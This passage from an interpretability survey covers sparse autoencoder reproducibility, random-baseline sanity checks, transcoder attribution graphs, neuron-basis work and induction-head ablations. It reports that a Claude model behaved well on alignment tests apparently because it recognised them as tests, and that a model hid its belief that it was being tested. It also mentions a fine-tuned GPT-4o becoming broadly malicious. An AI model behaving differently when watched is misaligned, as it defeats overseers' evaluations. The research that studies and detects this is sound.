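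This makes it hard to maintain that one SAE gives the definitive list of a model's features. But the latents that appear in only one run aren't necessarily false. If a model has millions of features and each dictionary has room for 131,000, two dictionaries could both be correct and overlap only partly. Different runs could also divide the same concept differently, just as Anthropic's larger dictionaries split one base64 latent into three. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a practical way to break up activations rather than a complete or universal inventory of features.

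Whether 30% is a lot depends on what chance would produce. With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so near-identical latents in two runs can't be a coincidence. Weaker matches are harder to judge, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, presented at ICML, reports every measure of agreement alongside the value for random dictionaries. With limited computation, an SAE's reconstruction error could seem to have settled while the agreement between its directions across runs was barely above chance (within 1.5%). Some disagreement between SAEs may therefore result only from stopping training too early.

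### Frozen random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. Two versions froze one component at random values and trained the rest. Freezing the decoder made each latent's direction arbitrary. Freezing the encoder meant that an arbitrary pattern and an adjustable threshold determined when each latent fired. A third version let training move the decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

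These are the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, in the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 0.50. The editing test changes latents at a word such as "Paris" to try to make the model place the city in Japan but still say that its people speak French. In the automated description test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the version with the restricted decoder scored 0.88.

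According to the abstract, the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the baseline probing score comes from the random decoder, and the other two baseline scores come from the restricted decoder. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three measures, because the random decoder is poor at editing and the restricted decoder is clearly behind on probing.

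The restricted decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, which is far more than expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any latent, but their calculation uses a similarity of 0.8, and a latent can be useful with much less. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the freedom to move can't explain all of the baseline's success.

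The description scores need the most careful interpretation. They are based on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The restricted-decoder version has a normally trained encoder, so its describable latents are not very surprising. The random encoder is the better control here, and with it only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for arbitrary patterns, and a reader shown only the best examples, such as a latent for words about kindness, would probably think they were meaningful.

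In repeated runs, the trained SAEs also did better than the word "match" suggests. Across two Gemma layers and one in Llama 3 8B, with three runs each, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But many of the differences were small, and the paper argues that the gap should be large if training finds the model's features and random directions don't.

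Some of the tests may be unable to show a large gap between trained SAEs and baselines. The editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In the later Gemma layer, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. No method worked there, so the similar scores don't show whether the trained SAE is better. In the middle layer, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the random decoder 0.55. The gap is larger than it looks, because the trained SAE is about 0.22 above the score for doing nothing and the random decoder only about 0.05.

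The experiment on synthetic data, where the true features are known, changed between versions of the paper. The first abstract said that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. The later version says that three of the four designs recovered 7% to 9%, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. In the more realistic setting, where some features were rarer than others, nearly all the missing features were rare, which fits Anthropic's finding that Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs mostly lacked latents for rare concepts. The test was severe, with 20 features active at a time in 100 dimensions, whereas the Gemma SAEs above used 160 latents at a time in 2,304.

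*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also narrowed its conclusion. In February, it concluded that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract for the ICML 2026 version says instead that current evaluation metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and the paper now calls itself a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". The evidence supports this narrower conclusion, because a test that random components can nearly pass doesn't show whether the trained ones are meaningful.

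### Tests that can tell the difference

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the tests themselves by running six SAEBench tests repeatedly on the same SAE, tracking their scores during training, and comparing three of them with ground truth on synthetic data. Two tests, which measure how removing latents affects a probe, gave some SAEs lower scores the longer they trained, and Chanin recommends abandoning both. Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times. On many of the tests, a different variant scored highest each time.

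Korznikov and colleagues had tested the frozen dictionaries with SAEBench's original probing test, which has five datasets. Chanin found that when this test uses one latent, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between the trained SAE and the random decoder was 0.03, slightly below that threshold. The most reliable test in the audit was a newer probing test built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, for which a difference of 0.004 is enough. Those datasets were first used as evidence against the usefulness of SAEs, but they now provide the best available way to compare them. Running the frozen dictionaries on the newer test would detect much smaller differences than the February experiment could.

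Another paper, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), looked for measures that random components fail. It applied SAEs to CLIP, a model that processes images and text, using photographs of birds and everyday scenes that people had already labelled in detail. It compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Two existing scores hardly changed between the trained SAEs and these controls, and a third rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones. Two other scores, which check latents against the labelled concepts, were clearly lower for the controls, and one fell almost to zero. So trained SAEs learn something that untrained ones lack, at least in this model. But these two scores work only for labelled concepts, and the strongest argument for SAEs is that they can find unlabelled ones.

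## Which groups left sparse autoencoders and which built on them, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, simple methods beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at probing and steering, and the groups that had invested most in SAEs responded in different ways. Google DeepMind stopped trying to improve SAEs, then released a more complete set of them. Anthropic turned to transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, and by 2026 was also using tools that have no dictionary. At Goodfire, an interpretability company, a researcher who had helped discover superposition concluded that they had misinterpreted what they found.

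Only the Goodfire researcher gave up superposition, the claim that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. DeepMind ended a research programme but kept using sparse autoencoders, while Anthropic changed to a new tool that also depends on superposition.

### Google DeepMind steps back

Smith and colleagues announced DeepMind's decision in March 2025, together with their results on detecting harmful requests. They wrote that these results were disheartening but would not have been enough on their own to justify the decision. Other groups had found similar results for probing, steering and unlearning, and the few clear successes came from rather contrived tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where SAEs beat a simple method.

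The argument is about where to direct effort. Smith and colleagues couldn't say why SAEs had failed, but the argument doesn't depend on knowing the reason. They also doubted whether a model has a definite list of "true concepts".

They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they did not call SAEs useless or tell others to stop working on them. They admitted that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and took the Matryoshka design's progress on feature absorption as a good sign. They wanted further SAE work to focus on understanding such flaws, or on making SAEs need much less compute, instead of on improving sparsity and reconstruction scores. Their own team planned to turn to comparing models before and after further training, and to studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

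In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as their goal. They proposed that interpretability projects each have a "proxy task", which can be measured on today's models and stands in for a long-term safety goal. They also recommended that researchers first try prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and invent a new method only when those fail.

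In Nanda and colleagues' main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions. The example is persuasive about how little work the method takes, but less so about what happened inside the model. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to verify that such a change comes from suppressing awareness of the test and not from a side effect of the intervention.

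They also felt that their own work in the six months after Anthropic's October 2023 article had taught them little about whether SAEs could make any given activation readable. They had lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low it needed to be. They still recommended SAEs for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a particular person.

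Some forum readers objected that demanding a practical payoff within ten years steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The SAE record supports DeepMind on the narrower point, since after a year of better scores researchers still didn't know whether SAEs were useful. The record doesn't show that full reverse engineering is impossible, and DeepMind acknowledged that it might still work with more time and investment.

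In the same month, the team released dictionaries for all ten Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release covered every layer, whereas the 2024 release had covered only three layers of the largest Gemma 2 model. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team trained the dictionaries with a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption and added a penalty against latents that fire too often. Both changes address flaws that critics of SAEs had described.

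DeepMind repeated in the announcement that basic SAE research was still a low priority. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain the release as a response to "a surge of recent work" that used SAEs to study models and their circuits. So within nine months of suggesting that the field had over-invested in SAEs, DeepMind was releasing them to meet increased outside demand.

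### From latents to attribution graphs

Much of that demand came from a method that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025, in two articles about Claude 3.5 Haiku. An SAE lists what is present in the activations at one place in a model but not how the model got from there to its answer. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap. As nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, explains, a transcoder usually learns to predict what comes out of an MLP layer from what goes in:

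D · ReLU(Ex + b) + c ≈ MLP(x)

A transcoder is built almost the same way as an SAE, but it is trained to output what an MLP layer would compute from the input, rather than the input itself. Each latent therefore represents a small step of computation that reads one direction and writes another. In the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used, a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

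Anthropic's best-known example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". An attribution graph traces how the model reached that answer. The numbers in step 3 are invented.

1. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and run the prompt. Only a small fraction of the latents fire. Some of them respond to Dallas, some to Texas and some to capitals, and some make the word "Austin" more likely.
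2. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, add the difference back as an "error node". Hold each attention head's pattern at the values it had in the real model. The copy now gives exactly the same answer as the original on this prompt.
3. Work out how much each latent contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns held constant, the contribution is simply the first latent's value times a weight, which measures how well what it writes matches what the second one reads. If the Dallas latent has a value of 5 and its weight to the Texas latent is 0.6, it contributes 3. If the Texas latent's total input is 4 and other latents supply 0.4, the remaining 0.6 comes from error nodes, so the graph cannot account for 15% of it.
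4. Discard the weak connections and group latents with similar meanings. What remains is a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, joined by another from "capital" to Austin.
5. Test the path in the real model. When Anthropic replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The swap in step 5 shows that the model uses something like "Texas" as an intermediate result in reaching its answer. Without the swap, the graph would only be a plausible diagram, and no score for how easily people can describe a latent could establish that the model works this way.

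Transcoders keep most of the assumptions behind SAEs: each concept is a direction, only a few are active at once, and training with a sparsity penalty and a reconstruction error can find the right ones. Absorption and splitting can therefore occur in transcoders too. Smith and colleagues explicitly included transcoders when they predicted that SAE-based methods were unlikely to transform the field soon. Transcoders do improve on SAEs in one way, because a graph built from them gives a specific prediction about one prompt that can be tested and found wrong.

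Attribution graphs also have weaknesses. They hold attention patterns constant, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does. Anthropic published a method for adding this explanation in July 2025 and, a week later, a toy model of transcoders that reproduce a layer's output by the wrong mechanism. In February 2026, a forum post argued that training encourages this in cross-layer transcoders. The sparsity penalty could explain why. If a Dallas latent can write directly to the last layer, the transcoder can reduce this penalty by connecting Dallas straight to Austin without activating a Texas latent. The answer would be right, but the graph would omit a step that the model takes.

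An attribution graph also explains only one prompt. Olah and colleagues still wanted a description that holds for every prompt, which would mean dealing with the interference weights that these graphs mostly avoid. They worried that their dictionaries of tens of millions of latents would eventually have to grow to billions.

Anthropic returned to interference weights in August 2026 with *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). Turner and colleagues broke a one-layer transformer into connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, then scored each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps. The study assumes superposition, so Anthropic was still building on the premise behind SAEs seventeen months after its first attribution graphs.

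### Graphs on open models, and a failure on GPT-2

Outsiders could not check the Claude results directly, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. In May 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released circuit-tracer, a free library for making attribution graphs on open models, and Neuronpedia put an interactive version online. The library's tutorial repeats the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders from DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release. The path is similar, and swapping the state changes the answer, as it did in Claude. This extends the result to another company's model, although people connected to Anthropic wrote the tool.

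Other groups soon joined in. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint survey by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, had 18 contributors, including Neel Nanda from DeepMind, Tom McGrath from Goodfire and Gonçalo Paulo from the research group EleutherAI. Such cooperation spreads a method quickly, but it also means many of the people best placed to check the method have worked on it together. By spring 2026, Neuronpedia had announced circuit tracing that included attention.

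In January 2025, Paulo, Nora Belrose and a colleague at EleutherAI reported that transcoder latents were easier to interpret than SAE latents. They also proposed a "skip" transcoder, in which a simple linear map handles part of the layer's computation and the latents account for the rest. DeepMind trained transcoders with and without the linear map for Gemma Scope 2 and found that it always helped.

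A less successful replication on GPT-2 small used ordinary SAEs. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues had published a method for building "sparse feature circuits", which link SAE latents in different parts of a model. A small team rewrote the method, fixed some bugs, and tried to explain individual predictions on ordinary text. The team published its results on LessWrong after Anthropic's two articles.

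The method estimates a latent's importance by multiplying its value by the rate at which the loss changes with that value. It estimates the connections between latents in a similar way. If latent A affects C both directly and through B, the method subtracts the indirect effect from the connection between A and C to avoid counting it twice.

The team first checked the prompt "Copyright (C", where earlier work with a different method had found latents that carried a guess about the next word from layer to layer. The new method found at least one of the same latents. The team then looked at the most important latent just before the output on five prompts:

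| Prompt | Model's first choice | What the top latent made more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6%) | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9%) | Computer code |

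The team counted only the first and fourth as matching the model's choice, and tracing those two further back did not help. For each, the team listed the three latents that fed into it most strongly. Two had no clear meaning, and the third responded to casual exclamations, which have little to do with parentheses or Hamlet.

The team concluded that SAEs, which each approximate one place in the model, cannot be combined into full explanations. It suspected, reasonably, that Anthropic's graphs worked because their transcoders spanned several layers, but it didn't test cross-layer transcoders on the same prompts. Anthropic had also used a much larger model and far larger dictionaries. The Gemma 2 version of the Dallas graph used transcoders that each covered a single layer, so spanning layers can't always be necessary. DeepMind recommends the single-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 for this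 kind of work, and trained fully cross-layer ones only for the two smallest models.

Five prompts is also a very small sample, and "surnames of various Michaels" seems a reasonable partial explanation of "Jordan". The upstream connections added nothing, which is more damaging because a circuit is supposed to show why the model does something.

Individual researchers have kept working towards replacing all of a model's attention and MLP components. In November 2026, nuppal described doing this in GPT-2 using three kinds of transcoder, with about 10 to 20 latents active per token in the part that determines where heads attend.

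### OpenAI's sparse models

OpenAI used SAEs for one of the more convincing discoveries of 2025. It had found that training GPT-4o to give bad advice in one narrow area could make the model malicious in general. In June, its researchers used an SAE to compare the model before and after this training. One of the latents whose activity had risen most responded to text about morally dubious characters, and steering against it made the model behave better. SAEs have the best case over probes in work like this, where nobody has to name the concept in advance.

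Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's 2024 work on SAEs, took another approach in November 2025. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. This let them trace how one model closed a quoted string in Python code. The model recorded whether the opening mark was single or double, used an attention head to copy this to the end of the string, and predicted the matching mark.

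This approach doesn't need a second network to interpret the first. Anthropic had tried a related idea, which focused on making activations sparse, but abandoned it before turning to SAEs. However, researchers have to train a new model, which takes far more computation than training an ordinary model of the same ability. Two weeks later, Google DeepMind wrote that it saw no sign of inherently interpretable models becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems.

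### What Anthropic uses in 2026

Anthropic still uses SAEs to examine Claude. In June 2026, it called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour and described a typical investigation. Researchers find conversations in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important latents that fired, and use those latents to monitor other conversations or build attribution graphs. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, researchers compared contrasting prompts to narrow down the relevant latents.

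They had to narrow down the latents because a single conversation can activate thousands or even millions of them, many related to grammar or particular words. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn and train an SAE on the averages. If 50 latents fire on each token of a 500-token answer, an ordinary SAE produces 25,000 values to look through, while one trained on averages produces about 50.

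In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent in the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, at 74% compared with 95% for the ordinary latents. Both tests compare one SAE with another, so they don't show whether an investigator would do better by giving the conversation to a language model and asking what went wrong.

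Anthropic's newer tools move further from the SAE's dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers, had co-led the study in which SAE probes performed worse than simple baselines on 113 datasets.

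This method keeps the idea of an autoencoder but drops the fixed list of latents and the requirement that each concept be a direction. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. AI agents using the method also beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and as with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good explanation, so the team checked its case studies by other methods.

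Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, still uses directions to represent concepts but does not require training a dictionary. It measures how small changes inside the model affect its output, averages these effects over many texts, and produces one linear map per layer for identifying the concepts the model is representing. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

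In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that full decomposition into interpretable parts had historically been the team's main focus, but that its priorities had also shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may become a less reliable safeguard. Anthropic is still pursuing basic research into how models think.

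This is close to the course DeepMind had announced a year earlier. Both companies have stopped making their work depend on finding every feature in superposition, though neither has said that models don't contain such features.

### Goodfire goes back to neurons

In November 2026, Nick Cammarata directly challenged superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that introduced the idea in 2019. A car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there to recover it later. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

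Cammarata blames InceptionV1's unreadable late layers on its architecture. Cammarata retrained the model with modern improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In language models, much of the apparent mixing of meanings comes from neurons that start with one meaning and expand to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

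Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. It splits the activity of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B into positive and negative halves, and gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main job. In Anthropic's 2023 blind test, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The two figures come from very different models and tests, and Cammarata acknowledges that the new one depends on how much weak activity counts and on what qualifies as one job.

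A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge used them to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text, so a description such as "mentions Colorado" would pass even if it missed some of the neuron's other uses. In a harder test, the team removed each neuron and used its description to simulate it token by token. The simulation achieved 73% of the possible repair, though the test covered only strong activity.

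The team knows the case for superposition well. Curt Tigges helped build SAELens, and Tom McGrath, another member, replicated Anthropic's toy model in 2022. Goodfire had also trained and released SAEs. Goodfire's methods may soon have a practical role, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, lists it among four outside groups that will evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards.

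Readable neurons would make SAEs less necessary, but they wouldn't rule out superposition everywhere. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons that all write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so their directions have to overlap there even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. The evidence against superposition therefore applies mainly to the MLP layers, whereas many SAEs are trained on the residual stream.

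Four days after the study, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out in a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including on inputs unlike the training data. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough for this goal.

Some support came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but its output is simple because it adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Even so, they note that few interpretability tools are built on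 neurons, and that most still use learned features, directions or language models that describe activations.

### A new case for larger dictionaries

Academic researchers Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue that the field gave up on the original goal of SAEs too soon. Their October 2026 paper, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, starts by assuming that a model has a definite set of basic features. A small SAE should then learn the most common features first, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones. For example, if a small SAE has a latent for dogs, a large one should have latents for both dogs and poodles.

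This leads to three predictions. Larger SAEs should find many of the same features as smaller ones, SAEs trained on different data should agree on features common in both datasets, and a large enough SAE should recover general features as well as their more specific versions. Peng and colleagues report that all three held for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and conclude that making SAEs larger is promising. If they are right, the splitting and absorption that discouraged other groups may result partly from dictionaries that are too small.

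However, they tested two models that turn whole texts into vectors, not the internal activations of a language model as it generates text. The theory also has to explain why two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. Testing SAEs with many more than 131,000 latents on that model would show whether larger SAEs share a higher proportion.

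## Induction heads tested again, 2024 to 2026

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models, but they removed the heads only from small ones. The first ablations in larger models, in July 2024, seemed to confirm this. A better-controlled comparison in February 2025 found that when a large model learns a task from a few examples, it depends mainly on a different kind of attention head. Later that year, another group trained models in a way that encouraged copying much less, and these models learned most tasks from examples about as well as ordinary models.

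### How the heads form

The 2022 work had shown that induction heads appear suddenly during training, but not why. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a two-layer attention-only transformer trained on images of handwritten characters. The model saw two characters, each followed by a label, then saw one of them again and had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help.

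For a long time the model only guessed between the two labels in its context. Then its accuracy rose quickly from 50% to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. To find the cause of the jump, the team retrained the model with some of its computations held at their ideal values from the start, a method they call clamping. They concluded that three things have to develop together: the previous-token head in the first layer, the induction head's ability to match the current character with an earlier occurrence, and the induction head's ability to copy the label to the output.

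A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this produces a jump. Suppose performance depends on the product abc, where each number measures how well the model has learned one part and 1 is perfect. If all three are 0.1, doubling a raises the product by only 0.001, but if b and c are already 1, the same change raises it by 0.1. Improving one part therefore helps little until the others have been learned, so progress is very slow at first and then fast. In the real network, increasing the number of characters in the data slowed the learning of matching, while increasing the number of labels slowed the learning of copying.

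The study also found that ablating one head at a time can mislead. The second layer had eight heads, and several were strong induction heads. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy to about 98%, but so did removing all the others. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. A researcher could easily have concluded from the single-head results that most of the heads did nothing, when they were backups for each other.

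None of this tests the larger claim, because the correct label was always in the prompt and the model had to find and copy it, which is what an induction head does.

### Ablations in two larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured few-shot accuracy (correct answers after a few worked examples) instead of the token-loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used, which measures how much prediction improves later in a text.

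They scored every head on repeated random tokens, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with its average over ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, 1% is about ten. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, like "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, "Foo" and "Bar" stood for pairings of word categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal or a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing would score about 50%. These are the accuracies with ten examples:

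| | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

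Removing the induction heads did far more damage than removing random ones, especially in Llama. The same was true on most of the ordinary language tasks tested. When Llama classified sentences as subjective or not, removing induction heads that made up 1% of its heads eliminated 64% of its gain from the examples, compared with 12% for random heads.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed something similar earlier. This lowered Llama's accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, almost as far as removing the heads did. The heads' induction-like attention evidently mattered. It must have worked by loose resemblance, since the word-pair task never gave the model an example with the same two words as the question.

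This was the kind of test the 2022 claim had needed, and it included a sensible random control. But in all these classification tasks, the possible answers were labels already in the examples, so a head that found and copied the right label would have been very useful. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that they had not tested whether induction heads were the only mechanism at work, and said that ablating one mechanism could not test this.

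### Function vector heads

Function vector heads were already another candidate. Roee Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Eric Todd and colleagues (2024) had found that a model given examples of a task forms a compact encoding of the task. If the prompt is "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the encoding stands for something like "give the opposite". Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples makes the model produce opposites. Todd's group called the encoding a function vector, and function vector heads are the attention heads that carry it.

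Researchers find these heads by their effect on the answer:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short". The examples no longer teach the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

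As an invented example, if the model gives "late" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.14 after the replacement, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt.

An induction head could not complete the example with "late", because the word isn't in the prompt. Many everyday uses of few-shot prompting, including translation and factual questions, also call for answers that aren't in the prompt. If induction heads were responsible for most few-shot learning, they would have to do much more than copy, as Olsson and colleagues had suggested they could.

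### Yin and Steinhardt compare the two

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested induction heads and function vector heads in the same 12 models. These were seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B, and the smallest had 70 million parameters. The study used 26 tasks to identify function vector heads and 19 others to measure the effect of removing heads, so the function vector heads were not tested on the tasks used to identify them.

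Each head received a function vector score, computed by the procedure above, and an induction score. The induction score was much like Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score and was measured on 50 random tokens repeated once.

The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores were mostly different from the 2% with the highest function vector scores. In seven of the 12 models the two groups didn't overlap at all, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. This means less in the small models, where 2% can be a single head. But even in the larger models the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores would therefore also remove some that encoded the task.

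Yin and Steinhardt first repeated the usual experiment, removing between 1% and 20% of the heads in order of their scores. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. Removing function vector heads lowered it even more, especially in larger models.

They then reran the experiment with what they call exclusion. They skipped any heads in the top 2% of function vector heads when removing induction heads, and any in the top 2% of induction heads when removing function vector heads. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, this protected about 20 heads each time.

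When those few heads were left in place, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still reduced it sharply, even when the strongest induction heads were kept. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

The comparison partly favours function vector heads because they are chosen for raising the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts, so removing them is almost bound to lower few-shot accuracy. Induction heads are chosen for where they attend on nonsense text. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing doesn't remove this advantage. But the advantage can't explain the result for induction heads. If few-shot accuracy depended mainly on them, removing a large number of them should have lowered it much more than removing random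 heads did.

The backup problem that Singh and colleagues found is also less serious for Yin and Steinhardt, who removed up to a fifth of all heads at once. That would have included most of the backup heads.

### Why the earlier studies had found otherwise

Yin and Steinhardt gave three reasons for the conflict and considered the difference in measures the most important. They repeated the exclusion experiment using the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the result reversed, and removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The 2022 paper had measured the token-loss difference, which induction heads do affect, but many readers took its results as evidence about a different ability that is also called in-context learning.

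The second reason is that the two kinds of head are correlated, and the third is that the 2022 ablations covered only small models, where induction heads matter more for few-shot accuracy.

Only the second of these applies to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models of 8 and 20 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the damage there came from heads that also encoded the task. This is plausible, but they didn't test the same models. The tasks could also explain part of the difference, since Crosbie and Shutova's all had answers that the model could copy from its examples.

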